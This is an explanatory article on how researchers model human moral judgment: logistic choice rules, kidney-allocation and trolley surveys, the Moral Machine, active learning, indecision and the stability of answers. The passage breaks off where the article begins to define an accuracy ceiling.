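# Modelling human moral judgment and decision-making

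## What is a model of moral judgment, and what would it have to get right?

A model of moral judgment is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns the verdict a person would give on it. The rule may be a formula with a few numbers, a short list of principles, or a computer program too large for anyone to read. Psychologists build such models to find out how people think about right and wrong. Philosophers compare them with ethical theories, and computer scientists would like to use them in software that has to choose between people's interests. How accurate a model can be depends a good deal on what it has to match, and researchers have tried to match several different things.

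### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependent. Who should get the kidney?

Researchers often return to this kind of case. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives some of the reasons: algorithms already influence who receives which organ, there are far fewer donors than patients, and who should come first is a serious ethical question. People also disagree about it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about pairs of patients described by six properties: life-years gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. On one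 pair that everyone saw, 14 of the 20 chose patient A, and on another, 12 did.

A model of this choice takes the description of the two patients as input and outputs the person's answer or, since people do not always answer alike, the probability of each answer. A feature is any property of a patient that the model uses, such as life-years gained, and a weight is the number by which the model multiplies a feature to express how much it counts. Whoever builds the model chooses the features, and if they leave out one that affects people's answers, adjusting the weights cannot add it.

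The simplest models add up the weighted features to give each patient a value, v, and then turn the gap between the two values into a probability with the logistic choice rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose a person's weights are 0.10 per life-year gained and 0.5 per dependent (the numbers are made up). Patient A scores 20 × 0.10 = 2.0, and Patient B scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A's score is 0.5 higher, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so P(A) is about 1 / (1 + 0.61), or 0.62. Under this model, the person would choose A about 62 times in 100.

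The formula makes some strong assumptions about the person. One dependent is worth exactly five life-years, so giving B a second dependent would bring B level with A and lower P(A) to 0.5. A third dependent counts for as much as the first. Only the difference between the patients matters, so giving both ten extra years changes nothing. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the person preferring the same patients, but it raises A's lead from 0.5 to 5 and P(A) from 0.62 to 0.99. The ratio between the weights therefore expresses what the person cares about, and their size expresses how reliably the person acts on it. One way to derive the rule, mentioned in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), is to suppose that a person's sense of each option's value includes some random error and that the person picks whichever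 option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic rule.

Researchers can't observe a person's weights directly, so they estimate them by searching for the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable. They then test the model on held-out data, meaning choices they didn't use for fitting. This test is needed because a model with enough adjustable numbers could reproduce the choices it was fitted to without capturing any general pattern. Cousins and colleagues fitted their models to 70 per cent of each person's kidney choices, tested them on the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 20 times.

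The usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out answers on which the person chose the option that the model rated more probable. Even a correct model may fall well short of a perfect score. If the person in the example chooses A 62 times in 100, always predicting A is wrong the other 38 times. People do change their answers when they see the same pair again, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) set out to measure this over as many as ten sessions.

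### The trolley problem and its vocabulary

Much of the evidence on moral judgment comes from a different case, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The philosopher Philippa Foot published a version in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the problem its name and its best-known variant, in which the bystander stands on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for vignettes like these, in which harming or killing some people would save more.

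People answer the switch and footbridge dilemmas differently, although both weigh one death against five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent endorsed the sacrifice at the switch, 72 per cent endorsed it when the worker's body stops the trolley but nobody has to push him, and 51 per cent endorsed it on the footbridge. This order was the same in every country. It is more reliable than the percentages, because the visitors selected themselves and Awad and colleagues estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men. A model whose only feature is the number of deaths cannot reproduce the difference, because the switch and the footbridge are then the same input and the logistic rule has to return the same probability for both.

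Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" response and refusing it a "deontological" one, borrowing both terms from ethics. Utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century, is the theory that one should always do what maximises total well-being, counting everybody's equally. Deontological theories, which philosophers associate above all with Immanuel Kant, hold that rights and duties limit what one may do to people, even for the sake of a better outcome.

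These labels can mislead. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out that a willingness to sacrifice people is only one implication of utilitarianism. Its core is impartial concern for everyone, including distant strangers. Several studies have linked "utilitarian" answers to psychopathic traits, which would be very odd if those answers expressed concern for the good of all. *Sidetracked by trolleys* observes that an egoist also rejects conventional moral rules. When a study reports that half of its participants were utilitarian, it means that half accepted a sacrifice. It is safest not to attribute an ethical theory to them, especially since ordinary people rarely reason from one.

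### A rating, a choice, an action, a reason

A model of moral judgment might predict what people say somebody else should do, what they say they would do themselves, what they do when the situation is real, or their reasons for any of these. Researchers often move between these four without comment, even though they do not always agree. For example, Awad and colleagues report answers to the trolley website's question, "What should the man in blue do?", as moral decisions.

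Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students two questions about each of a set of sacrificial dilemmas, one beginning "Is it acceptable to" and the other "Would you". The probability of a yes to the sacrifice was 0.43 for the acceptability question and 0.51 for the question about the student's own choice. The same students answered both questions about the same stories, so a single predicted probability that was right for one question would be wrong for the other.

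Choices and ratings of wrongness can differ in the weights they give to factors, as well as in level. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment in which participants said they would be more likely to sacrifice one brother to save five other brothers than one stranger to save five strangers, but rated the two acts as equally wrong. A model of the choice therefore needs a weight for kinship that a model of the rating does not.

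It also matters whose judgment the researcher asks about. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) had English and Chinese participants estimate how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable, and then say how likely they were to carry it out themselves. Participants put other people's acceptance higher than their own likelihood of acting, which reversed the gap found in earlier studies. Jiang and Harvey think this is because the earlier studies asked what participants themselves found acceptable. That seems right to me, but their studies did not ask the same people both versions of the question.

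Real conduct is much harder to study. Tassy and colleagues cite one experiment with real consequences, in which participants agreed to inflict more pain on someone than they judged acceptable. *Virtual Morality* calls the relationship between moral judgment and action unclear.

Two raters can agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared people with five large language models. Both rated, on six-point scales, the character and motives of a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. The language models broadly reproduced the human ratings of character, which were generally higher when the physician reported the fraud. Comparing only those ratings would have missed a difference in the motives that people and the language models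 attributed to the physician. Among the 125 people whose version set the events in their own team, reporting the fraud barely changed the rating for wanting to help others (−0.01 points) and somewhat increased the rating for wanting to harm a colleague (+0.66). In all five language models, reporting raised the rating for wanting to help by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, while the rating for hostility changed little and in no consistent direction.

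### Matching the answers and matching the process

The reasons people give for their moral judgments are data, just as their ratings are, but they may not accurately describe the process that produced the judgments. Kahane and colleagues cite considerable evidence that people often have no introspective access to the factors their judgments respond to. A model can predict both the ratings and the reasons well and still be wrong about the process.

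Two patients are alike except that one has three dependents and the other has one. With a weight of 0.5 per dependent, the first patient scores 1.0 higher, and the logistic rule gives a 0.73 probability of choosing that patient. A person who asks only whether a patient has any dependents would see a tie. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed described this kind of yes-or-no rule. But the two models may well agree on the many pairs that do not set three dependents against one.

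Cousins and colleagues built models that can represent such rules. Their model passes each feature through its own curve, which can jump at a threshold or stay flat, and then adds up the results. For one participant, labelled P4, this model reached an accuracy of 0.78 and an ordinary logistic model reached 0.76, each with a margin of 0.04 or 0.05. That difference is too small to show which model is more accurate, but the two models describe P4's judgments very differently. The logistic model adds the same amount for every dependent, whereas the threshold model gives the first dependent far more weight than the second and counts life-years gained only when the patient has no dependents.

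Nobody knows how P4 decides, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written themselves. One gave a patient a point each for the greater gain in life-years, having any dependents, and more than six years on the waiting list, with some random noise added. The threshold model predicted its choices with an accuracy of 0.76. The logistic model's accuracy was 0.74, even though it had the wrong process by construction. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak test of process. A better test would use pairs of patients for which the rival models predict different choices.

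### What the models are for, and what they leave open

How much the process matters depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants to explain moral thought needs a model to get the process right, because a formula that predicts well but gets the process wrong explains little. A philosopher who wants to test an ethical theory against intuitions can start with the verdicts alone. Kahane and colleagues note that many people like the idea that we should promote everyone's happiness, but reject utilitarianism when they see what it implies, for instance that a doctor might have to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. A good model of common judgment would show where and how much that judgment differs from a theory.

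Some automated decisions need even less from a model of moral judgment. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people to choose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight profiles, then used the answers to estimate weights for breaking ties. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the profiles in the same order, so a model that got the ranking right would be enough for this task. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and wrote that real use would have to involve doctors, policy-makers and the exchange's participants.

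Another reason for that caution is that a description of what people judge to be right does not establish what is right. "Most people would give the kidney to the younger patient" implies "The younger patient should get the kidney" only if we add a premise, for example that whatever most people judge to be right is right. That premise is itself a moral claim, so a survey could show that many people believe it but not that it is true. It is also not very plausible. A perfect model of moral judgment in a slave-owning society would reproduce that society's approval of slavery, and nobody should take the model's accuracy as an argument for slavery.

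The same difficulty arises in a milder form when people disagree. If 12 of 20 people pick patient A, a perfect model reproduces that split but doesn't show whether the 12 are right. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) says that cases like this often have no single objectively correct answer. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) warns that if human moral judgment reflects limited time, information and reasoning power, a system that imitates it may reproduce the effects of those limits.

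Many philosophers treat people's moral judgments as evidence about what is right, usually preferring considered judgments, which are made calmly and with knowledge of the facts. An accurate description of people's judgments is useful to these philosophers, but they still have to argue that the judgments deserve trust, and a model's high score on held-out data does not help them do so.

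## How are moral judgments collected?

Nearly all the data used to model moral judgment come from people answering questions about invented cases, and the form of the question limits what a model can learn from the answers. For example, someone may think that a kidney should go to the patient who has waited longer, unless the other has young children. They can't express that rule in a rating from one to six, and a series of choices between patients would reveal the exception only if a patient with young children was compared with one who had waited longer.

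### Ratings and questionnaires

In the simplest method, each participant reads one vignette and gives a numerical rating, as in Wu and Dreher's work with six-point scales. Researchers change a detail, show the versions to comparable groups and compare the average ratings. This is a good way to find out whether the detail matters at all. Participants can also express degrees of wrongness, for example by rating both a white lie and a murder as wrong but the murder as worse.

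But the rating scale has no fixed unit. One person's 4 may express as much disapproval as another's 5, and the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 5 to 6. Ratings are also poor evidence of the trade-offs a person would make. Two acts that both get a 4 appear equal, even if the same person would readily choose between them, as with the brothers and strangers in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*.

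Some questionnaires ask about general values rather than specific cases. The best known, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, asks how much various considerations matter when the respondent decides whether something is right or wrong. The answers are converted into scores for several concerns, including harm, fairness, loyalty and authority, which researchers can use to describe individuals and compare populations. But the scores don't show how people apply their values to a particular case. Two people with the same high score for fairness may still disagree about who should get a kidney, because one thinks fairness requires a waiting list and the other a lottery. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on a "value-action gap", in which people hold fairly stable values but apply them inconsistently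 to particular choices.

### Pairs with random features

A pairwise comparison shows two options and records which one the participant picks. If the researcher draws the features of the options at random, the survey is a conjoint design, a method that market researchers and political scientists also use. Suppose the options are patients on a waiting list, and a computer draws each patient's age independently of their other features. Young and old patients will then have, on average, the same number of dependents and the same time on the list, so if participants pick the young ones more often, age must be the reason. A single survey can measure the effects of many features this way.

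Researchers usually estimate a feature's effect as the average marginal component effect, which is how much more often participants choose an option with one value of the feature than an option with another, averaged over the other features. If participants save the younger group in 60 of 100 dilemmas and the older group in 40, the effect of age is 20 percentage points.

Very different preferences can produce this average. Everybody might lean slightly towards the young and save them 60 times in 100. Or a fifth of the participants might always save the young while the rest ignore age and split evenly, which also gives 20 + 40 = 60. Age might also matter a lot between two patients without dependents and not at all otherwise, which averaging over the other features would hide. Researchers need many answers from each person to tell these possibilities apart, but participants soon get tired.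 *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* had participants make 60 comparisons in a session.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this type is the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016. Visitors see a drawing of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed just before a crossing. The car can stay on course or swerve, either choice kills somebody, and the visitor has to click on one. The dilemmas vary nine factors: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, young or old, fit or overweight, of high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, many or few, and whether saving them requires the car to swerve. Visitors get 13 dilemmas at a time. One is completely random, and the site draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and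 status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 40 million decisions made by visitors to the Moral Machine website, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They treated the site as a conjoint design and estimated how much each factor, such as a character's age, changed the likelihood that visitors would spare that character. Visitors mostly spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men and people of high status over people of low status, and these two results have been the most controversial.

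A smaller number, 491,921, answered questions about themselves. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that preferences did not differ markedly with these personal characteristics, but that countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* notes that it also includes Kenya and South Africa. Visitors from these countries were more inclined than others to let the car stay on course. The Eastern cluster includes China, Japan, South Korea and several Middle Eastern countries. Visitors from this cluster had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for people crossing legally. In the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, visitors favoured women, the young and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets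 less strongly. *The Moral Machine experiment* found that such differences correlate with countries' institutions and cultural traits.

These numbers may not represent the people of those countries. The visitors chose to take part, and the 42-country trolley study, which used the same website, has already shown how unrepresentative its visitors can be. Forty million answers make the random error tiny but do not reduce this bias. If visitors favour the young by ten points more than their compatriots do, the survey's estimate will be precise but ten points too high. Comparisons between countries are a little safer, because a bias that all countries share would cancel out. But visitors may be more unusual in countries where few people are online.

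Some visitors may also not have taken the task seriously. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, objects that the site works like a game, and asks what happens when somebody gets bored partway through and whether visitors understood that they were taking part in research. Sivill used data from a virtual-reality driving experiment instead. Many visitors did not finish. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, kept only people who had answered all 13 dilemmas exactly once, which left 51,122 of the 1.3 million respondents they report (other accounts say four million).

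Kuilman and colleagues scored each person's choices against six ethical principles, and their difficulties show how little a click records. One principle was to save as many years of human life as possible, but the drawings only distinguish children, adults and the elderly, so the researchers had to assume ages of 10, 35 and 60 and a life expectancy of 85. A choice often fitted several principles, and in some dilemmas a principle favoured neither side.

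In the best-known objection to the survey's format, *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that people appear to want cars to spare women, the young and the rich because the survey forces them to choose whom to kill. Visitors had no option to have the car treat everyone alike. When Bigman and Gray ran several studies with a revised format, people preferred equal treatment. The team behind the original experiment agreed in a reply that how one measures these preferences can affect the results, but defended the survey's purpose. They argued that a car will sometimes be unable to save everyone but still able to determine which group survives, and that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens think about such situations.

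Both sets of results may well be correct. A visitor who has to choose between a child and an old man, and who thinks that cars should ignore age, could toss a coin or always keep the car on course, and neither habit would create an effect of age. The effect arose because many visitors used age to decide when they had to pick someone. This shows how they chose, but researchers have to ask about the rule itself to learn whether these visitors want manufacturers to build a preference for the young into every car.

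### Letting the answers pick the next question

Choosing pairs at random wastes many questions. If one patient is better on every feature, almost everybody will choose that patient, and the researcher learns nothing about how people trade features off. Active learning methods avoid this by using the answers so far to pick the next pair. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of how much weight the person gives each feature, then searches for the most informative next pair.

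Suppose a respondent's earlier answers show that they care about both life-years and dependents, but not whether they value one dependent as much as three life-years or eight. A good next question is whether they would choose a patient with one extra dependent or a patient with five extra life-years. If they choose the patient with the dependent, three is too low, and if not, eight is too high. The Bayesian version of the method assigns a probability to each plausible weight and chooses the pair of patients for which the answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. An older version chooses the pair closest to the boundary between pairs where it predicts the respondent will pick patient A and pairs where it predicts patient B.

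This relies on the earlier answers being a good guide. Keswani and colleagues identify three of its assumptions that may be false of moral judgments: the person's preferences don't change during the survey, the model has the right form, and the answers contain little noise. They simulated respondents who violated each assumption and compared the two active methods with random questions. Each test used 50 simulated respondents, who answered up to 50 comparisons between options with 3 to 15 features.

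Changes of mind hurt the active methods most. Some simulated respondents began with weights on every feature and later switched to using just one, as a tired person might, and others switched to completely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method generally recovered and again outperformed random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. The program's earlier questions had covered details of preferences that the respondent no longer held, and it kept using those answers to choose new questions.

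When the simulated respondents followed if-then rules but the program assumed weighted sums, active learning had little or no advantage, because choosing different questions cannot turn a weighted sum into another kind of rule. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when random error entered after the respondent had valued the two options, but mostly lost it when the weights varied from one question to the next.

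These people were simulated, so the results show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Some of the problems have remedies, such as giving less weight to early answers. But a researcher has to know which problem is present to choose a remedy, and 30 answers from one person are usually too few to identify it.

### Priorities about the whole rule

Even a perfectly consistent respondent may have views that pairwise comparisons miss. A decision rule gives a verdict for every possible case, and Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, start from the observation that people care about how such a rule behaves overall. They define a "priority" as a ranking of whole rules, represented by a score u(F) for each rule F. For example, the priority of saving more people scores a trolley rule by how often it spares the larger group, while proportionality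 scores it by how close each group's share of the harm is to some ideal share.

To find out what a priority implies for one case, they keep the rule's verdicts in all other cases fixed and change only this one:

Δ = u(F with verdict y here) − u(F with verdict y′ here)

The priority is perfectly separable if Δ is the same whatever the rule does in other cases. Saving more people is perfectly separable, because five people outnumber one no matter what happens at the next junction. The priority is inseparable if Δ is positive for some combinations of choices in the other cases and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if Δ is positive for half of those combinations and negative for the other half, with the same magnitude in each.

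A small trolley example, with made-up numbers in their formulas, shows how this affects a survey. There are two junctions, which come up equally often. At each, one person from the north of town is on one track and one person from the south is on the other. The respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to proportionality, meaning that north and south should each bear half the deaths. The remaining 0.1 goes to family, and the northerner at each junction is a relative. The proportionality score is minus the sum of the squared deviations from one half, and the family score is the share of cases in which the relative survives.

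| Spared at junctions 1 and 2 | Proportionality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | −0.5 | 1 | −0.35 |
| North, south | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| South, north | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| South, south | −0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |

A survey asks whom to spare at junction 1. If the rule spares the northerner at junction 2, proportionality favours the southerner at junction 1 by 0.5, and vice versa. The question doesn't mention junction 2, so proportionality cancels out for a respondent who gives both possibilities equal weight. Family favours the northerner either way, so the respondent leans towards the northerner, who is a relative, even though they care nine times as much about proportionality as about family. The same happens at junction 2. A model fitted to these answers recommends always sparing the northerner, which scores −0.35, close to the worst score of any available rule.

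Flanigan and Si prove that, in general, a perfectly inseparable priority cannot be detected from forced comparisons, even with unlimited data, as long as the respondent treats all the possibilities elsewhere symmetrically. Real respondents might not, since some may remember that they spared the north last time and spare the south now. Proportionality then does affect their answers, but a standard model would treat the alternation as inconsistency.

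Equal treatment is also inseparable. It requires the same verdict in two cases that differ only in, say, somebody's gender, so no verdict on a single case can violate it. This helps explain why Bigman and Gray's results differed so much from the Moral Machine's. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They have not tried this on people, and translating the stated priorities into formulas may be hard, since respondents may not know which version of proportionality they mean.

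### When people cannot decide

Forced comparisons also hide indecision. *Indecision Modeling*, by McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, sets out several mathematical models of why a person might decline to choose. In one, a person is undecided when the two options are too close in value. In others, a person is undecided when both options have low value, or when both have high value. If two candidates for a kidney are both excellent but one is sufficiently better, the first model predicts a choice, while the last may predict indecision. Participants in the kidney survey frequently expressed indecision when given the option.

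Flanigan and Si trace indecision to competing priorities. They add up the weighted evidence for each option separately, which gives two scores, s⁺ and s⁻. If the sum of the scores is below a threshold, there is little evidence for either option and the person is indifferent, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is large but the difference between the scores is small relative to it, the person is in conflict, as when a trolley will kill either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

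Suppose the evidence is 0.55 for the strangers and 0.45 for the mother. The sum is 1.0 and the difference is 0.10, so with both thresholds at 0.25 this is a conflict. If the evidence in another dilemma is 0.10 for one side and 0 for the other, the difference is still 0.10, but the sum is also only 0.10, so the person is indifferent. The logistic rule uses only the difference, so with the multiplier of 10 that Flanigan and Si use, it gives a probability of 0.73 in both dilemmas. It doesn't distinguish a difficult choice against one's mother from a choice that hardly matters. People do seem to struggle with such questions. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in the kidney interview transcripts of 18 of the 20 participants.

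Forcing undecided respondents to answer makes the estimated weights less accurate. In simulations where these respondents tossed a coin, went by their most important priority or picked the patient most like themselves, the weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were still good on average, losing between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the value at stake, but in the worst single case the loss was between 17 and 39 per cent. The harm from forcing an answer therefore depends on whether one wants to interpret the weights, get most decisions right, or avoid a few terrible ones.

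Allowing respondents to report indecision removed this error and improved the estimates further. With moderate thresholds, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs to 2. It was 0.16 for respondents who always chose exactly as the logistic rule says, and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. An undecided answer can be very informative because it shows that the considerations roughly balance, whereas a choice of A shows only that A is ahead. Letting respondents say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. Forced choice gave more accurate weights only when the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided most of the time.

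The simulated respondents reported indecision when they were undecided, apart from some noise. Real respondents may also report indecision to avoid the effort of thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Participants in the kidney survey often reported indecision, which fits either explanation.

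## How often do people change their answers, and how accurate can a model then be?

Someone who finds it hard to choose between two patients may pick patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, even though nothing about the patients has changed. A model that uses only information about the patients has to make the same prediction both times, so it will be wrong once. Until researchers know how often people change their answers, they can't tell whether 80 per cent accuracy is mediocre or close to the best possible. Most surveys can't show this because they ask each question only once, but three groups of researchers have asked people the same questions again.

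### Asking the same question again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could cause one death to save five people. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The characters had new names the second time, so that participants would be less likely to recognise the stories.

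About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many of these were only changes of degree, but between 8 and 20 per cent of participants, depending on the dilemma, crossed the midpoint, going from opposing a sacrifice to supporting it a week later, or the reverse. The average was 14 per cent, and roughly another 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint. Across the six dilemmas, 54 per cent of participants crossed the midpoint at least once, so the switching was not confined to a few people. In a third round a week later, people who had switched sides were more likely than others to switch again, which looks more like wavering than a lasting change of mind.

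*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas with answers to the items of two moral questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and found similar stability on three measures. Sacrificial dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other, but this apparently doesn't make the answers unusually unstable.

The kidney surveys used fewer people or shorter intervals but many more repetitions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies, with 19 and 52 participants who completed at least half of the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger one, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides. Participants gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the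 time on the pairs designed to be easy, and 86 to 90 per cent of the time on the four pairs that actually divided them. The paper's own summary gives a slightly higher rate of changed answers on controversial pairs, 10 to 18 per cent. Accidental choices cannot explain much of this, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

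In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used a similar design with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Each of the six repeated pairs appeared twice in a session, so a participant saw it six to ten times. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and least often on the easiest pairs.

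The researchers began with 1,410 people and kept these 404 after removing those who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions. People who come back three times and read carefully are probably more consistent than people who don't, so the public may change its answers more often than these participants did.

### How the usual measure flatters people

Both kidney papers measure consistency by response stability, which Keswani and colleagues define for each person and each repeated pair:

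response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times the person saw the pair)

Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, for an even split.

How often a person gives their less frequent answer is different from the share of people who switch between two occasions, although the percentages look alike. If a person gives their less frequent answer 14 per cent of the time, at random, two of their answers differ when exactly one is the less frequent answer, which has a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.24. So 14 per cent in a kidney study can mean considerably more switching than the 14 per cent of participants who crossed the midpoint in the sacrificial dilemmas.

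Response stability also makes people look more consistent than they are. A participant who decided by tossing a fair coin each time would split ten answers exactly five–five only about a quarter of the time. Every other split scores above 0.5 and none scores below it, so the participant's average score would be 0.62 rather than 0.5. The average rises to 0.66 with six presentations and to 0.75 with two, because two answers match half the time, which scores 1, and otherwise score 0.5.

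The distortion nearly disappears for people with a clear preference. Someone whose true probability of choosing A is 80 per cent scores almost exactly 0.80 on average over ten presentations. Close calls therefore look more stable than they are, and the overestimate is larger for a person who attended three sessions than for one who attended five.

### Which answers change?

People change their answers most often on close calls. To measure how close a pair was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues estimated that person's weights from the pairs that were not repeated, then used them to score both patients in each repeated pair. They treated a smaller gap between the scores as a more difficult choice. Response stability rose by 0.043 for each unit of the gap, after they controlled for the other factors below.

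The logistic choice rule predicts something like this, because two patients with nearly equal scores each have a probability near 0.5. But people seem to be more consistent in these cases than the rule predicts. In the larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a straight line fitted to the data gives an average response stability of 0.86 when the two scores are equal. If people chose at random between patients with equal scores, the average would be about 0.6. The line is only a rough guide at that point, but the difference is big. Many of these patients were probably tied only in the model, because participants were deciding by something that a weighted sum of the features missed.

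People who used more features were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy. They took each feature's share s of the total importance in a person's fitted model, and computed

entropy = −Σ s ln(s)

Entropy is 0 when only one feature matters, 0.69 when two matter equally, and 2.08 when all eight do. Each unit of entropy was associated with a 0.117 drop in response stability, so a person who weighed two features equally would be about 0.08 less stable than one who considered a single feature. This makes sense because someone who cares only about life-years never has to trade them off against anything.

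The stability of people's answers seems to depend much more on whether the differences between two patients conflict than on how many features differ. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* includes four pairs in which the patients differed on all five features. Stability was 86 to 88 per cent for three of the pairs and 99 per cent for the other, because one patient in that pair was better on nearly everything.

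Haste doesn't seem to explain why people change their answers, since the changed answers tend to be slower. In the pair that split participants most evenly, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest tendency for slower answers to be less stable. Nobody manipulated the time participants took, so this doesn't show that thinking longer makes people inconsistent. A difficult choice would make people both slower and more likely to change their answer.

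### Do people keep the same weights?

Six repeated pairs say little about how a person would answer all the others. To get at this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each of a participant's sessions, then had the models for two sessions predict the answers to the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is how far the two models agree, corrected for chance:

model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

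Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the models make the same prediction, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance if each picked at random but kept its overall frequency of choosing A. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance.

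Low agreement does not prove that the person's values have changed, because 60 answers are too few to pin down a model. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* provides a useful check. The researchers invented participants who applied a strict order of priorities with perfect consistency: longest wait first, then most dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these imaginary participants agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. For real participants the figure was 80 per cent, so more than half of the apparent disagreement could have arisen even if they had been perfectly consistent. (These figures are for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and have no correction for chance.)

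In the same analysis, models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, only 6 or 7 percentage points less than models of the same person on different days.

Keswani and colleagues found that model stability was slightly lower when more time had passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12). They then split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | What the fitted models look like |
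|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, then a similar narrowing |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features, with little change over time |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large shifts in their importance |

Because the dividing lines are medians, about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure, however consistent they were overall. The groups still help to show whose answers are hard to predict. For each participant, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of the answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher, on average, for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, networks trained on a single session also tended to become less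 accurate over the later sessions for people who were unstable on both measures.

Some of that 0.16 would appear even if nobody's values changed, because random answers make a person's session models differ and also make the person hard to predict. A better network could not remove the part of the error that comes from this randomness.

### The accuracy ceiling

It is possible to say exactly how much error no model can remove. Take a question to which the answer is A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The best a model can do is to predict whichever is more likely, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaging over all the questions in the test gives the accuracy ceiling:

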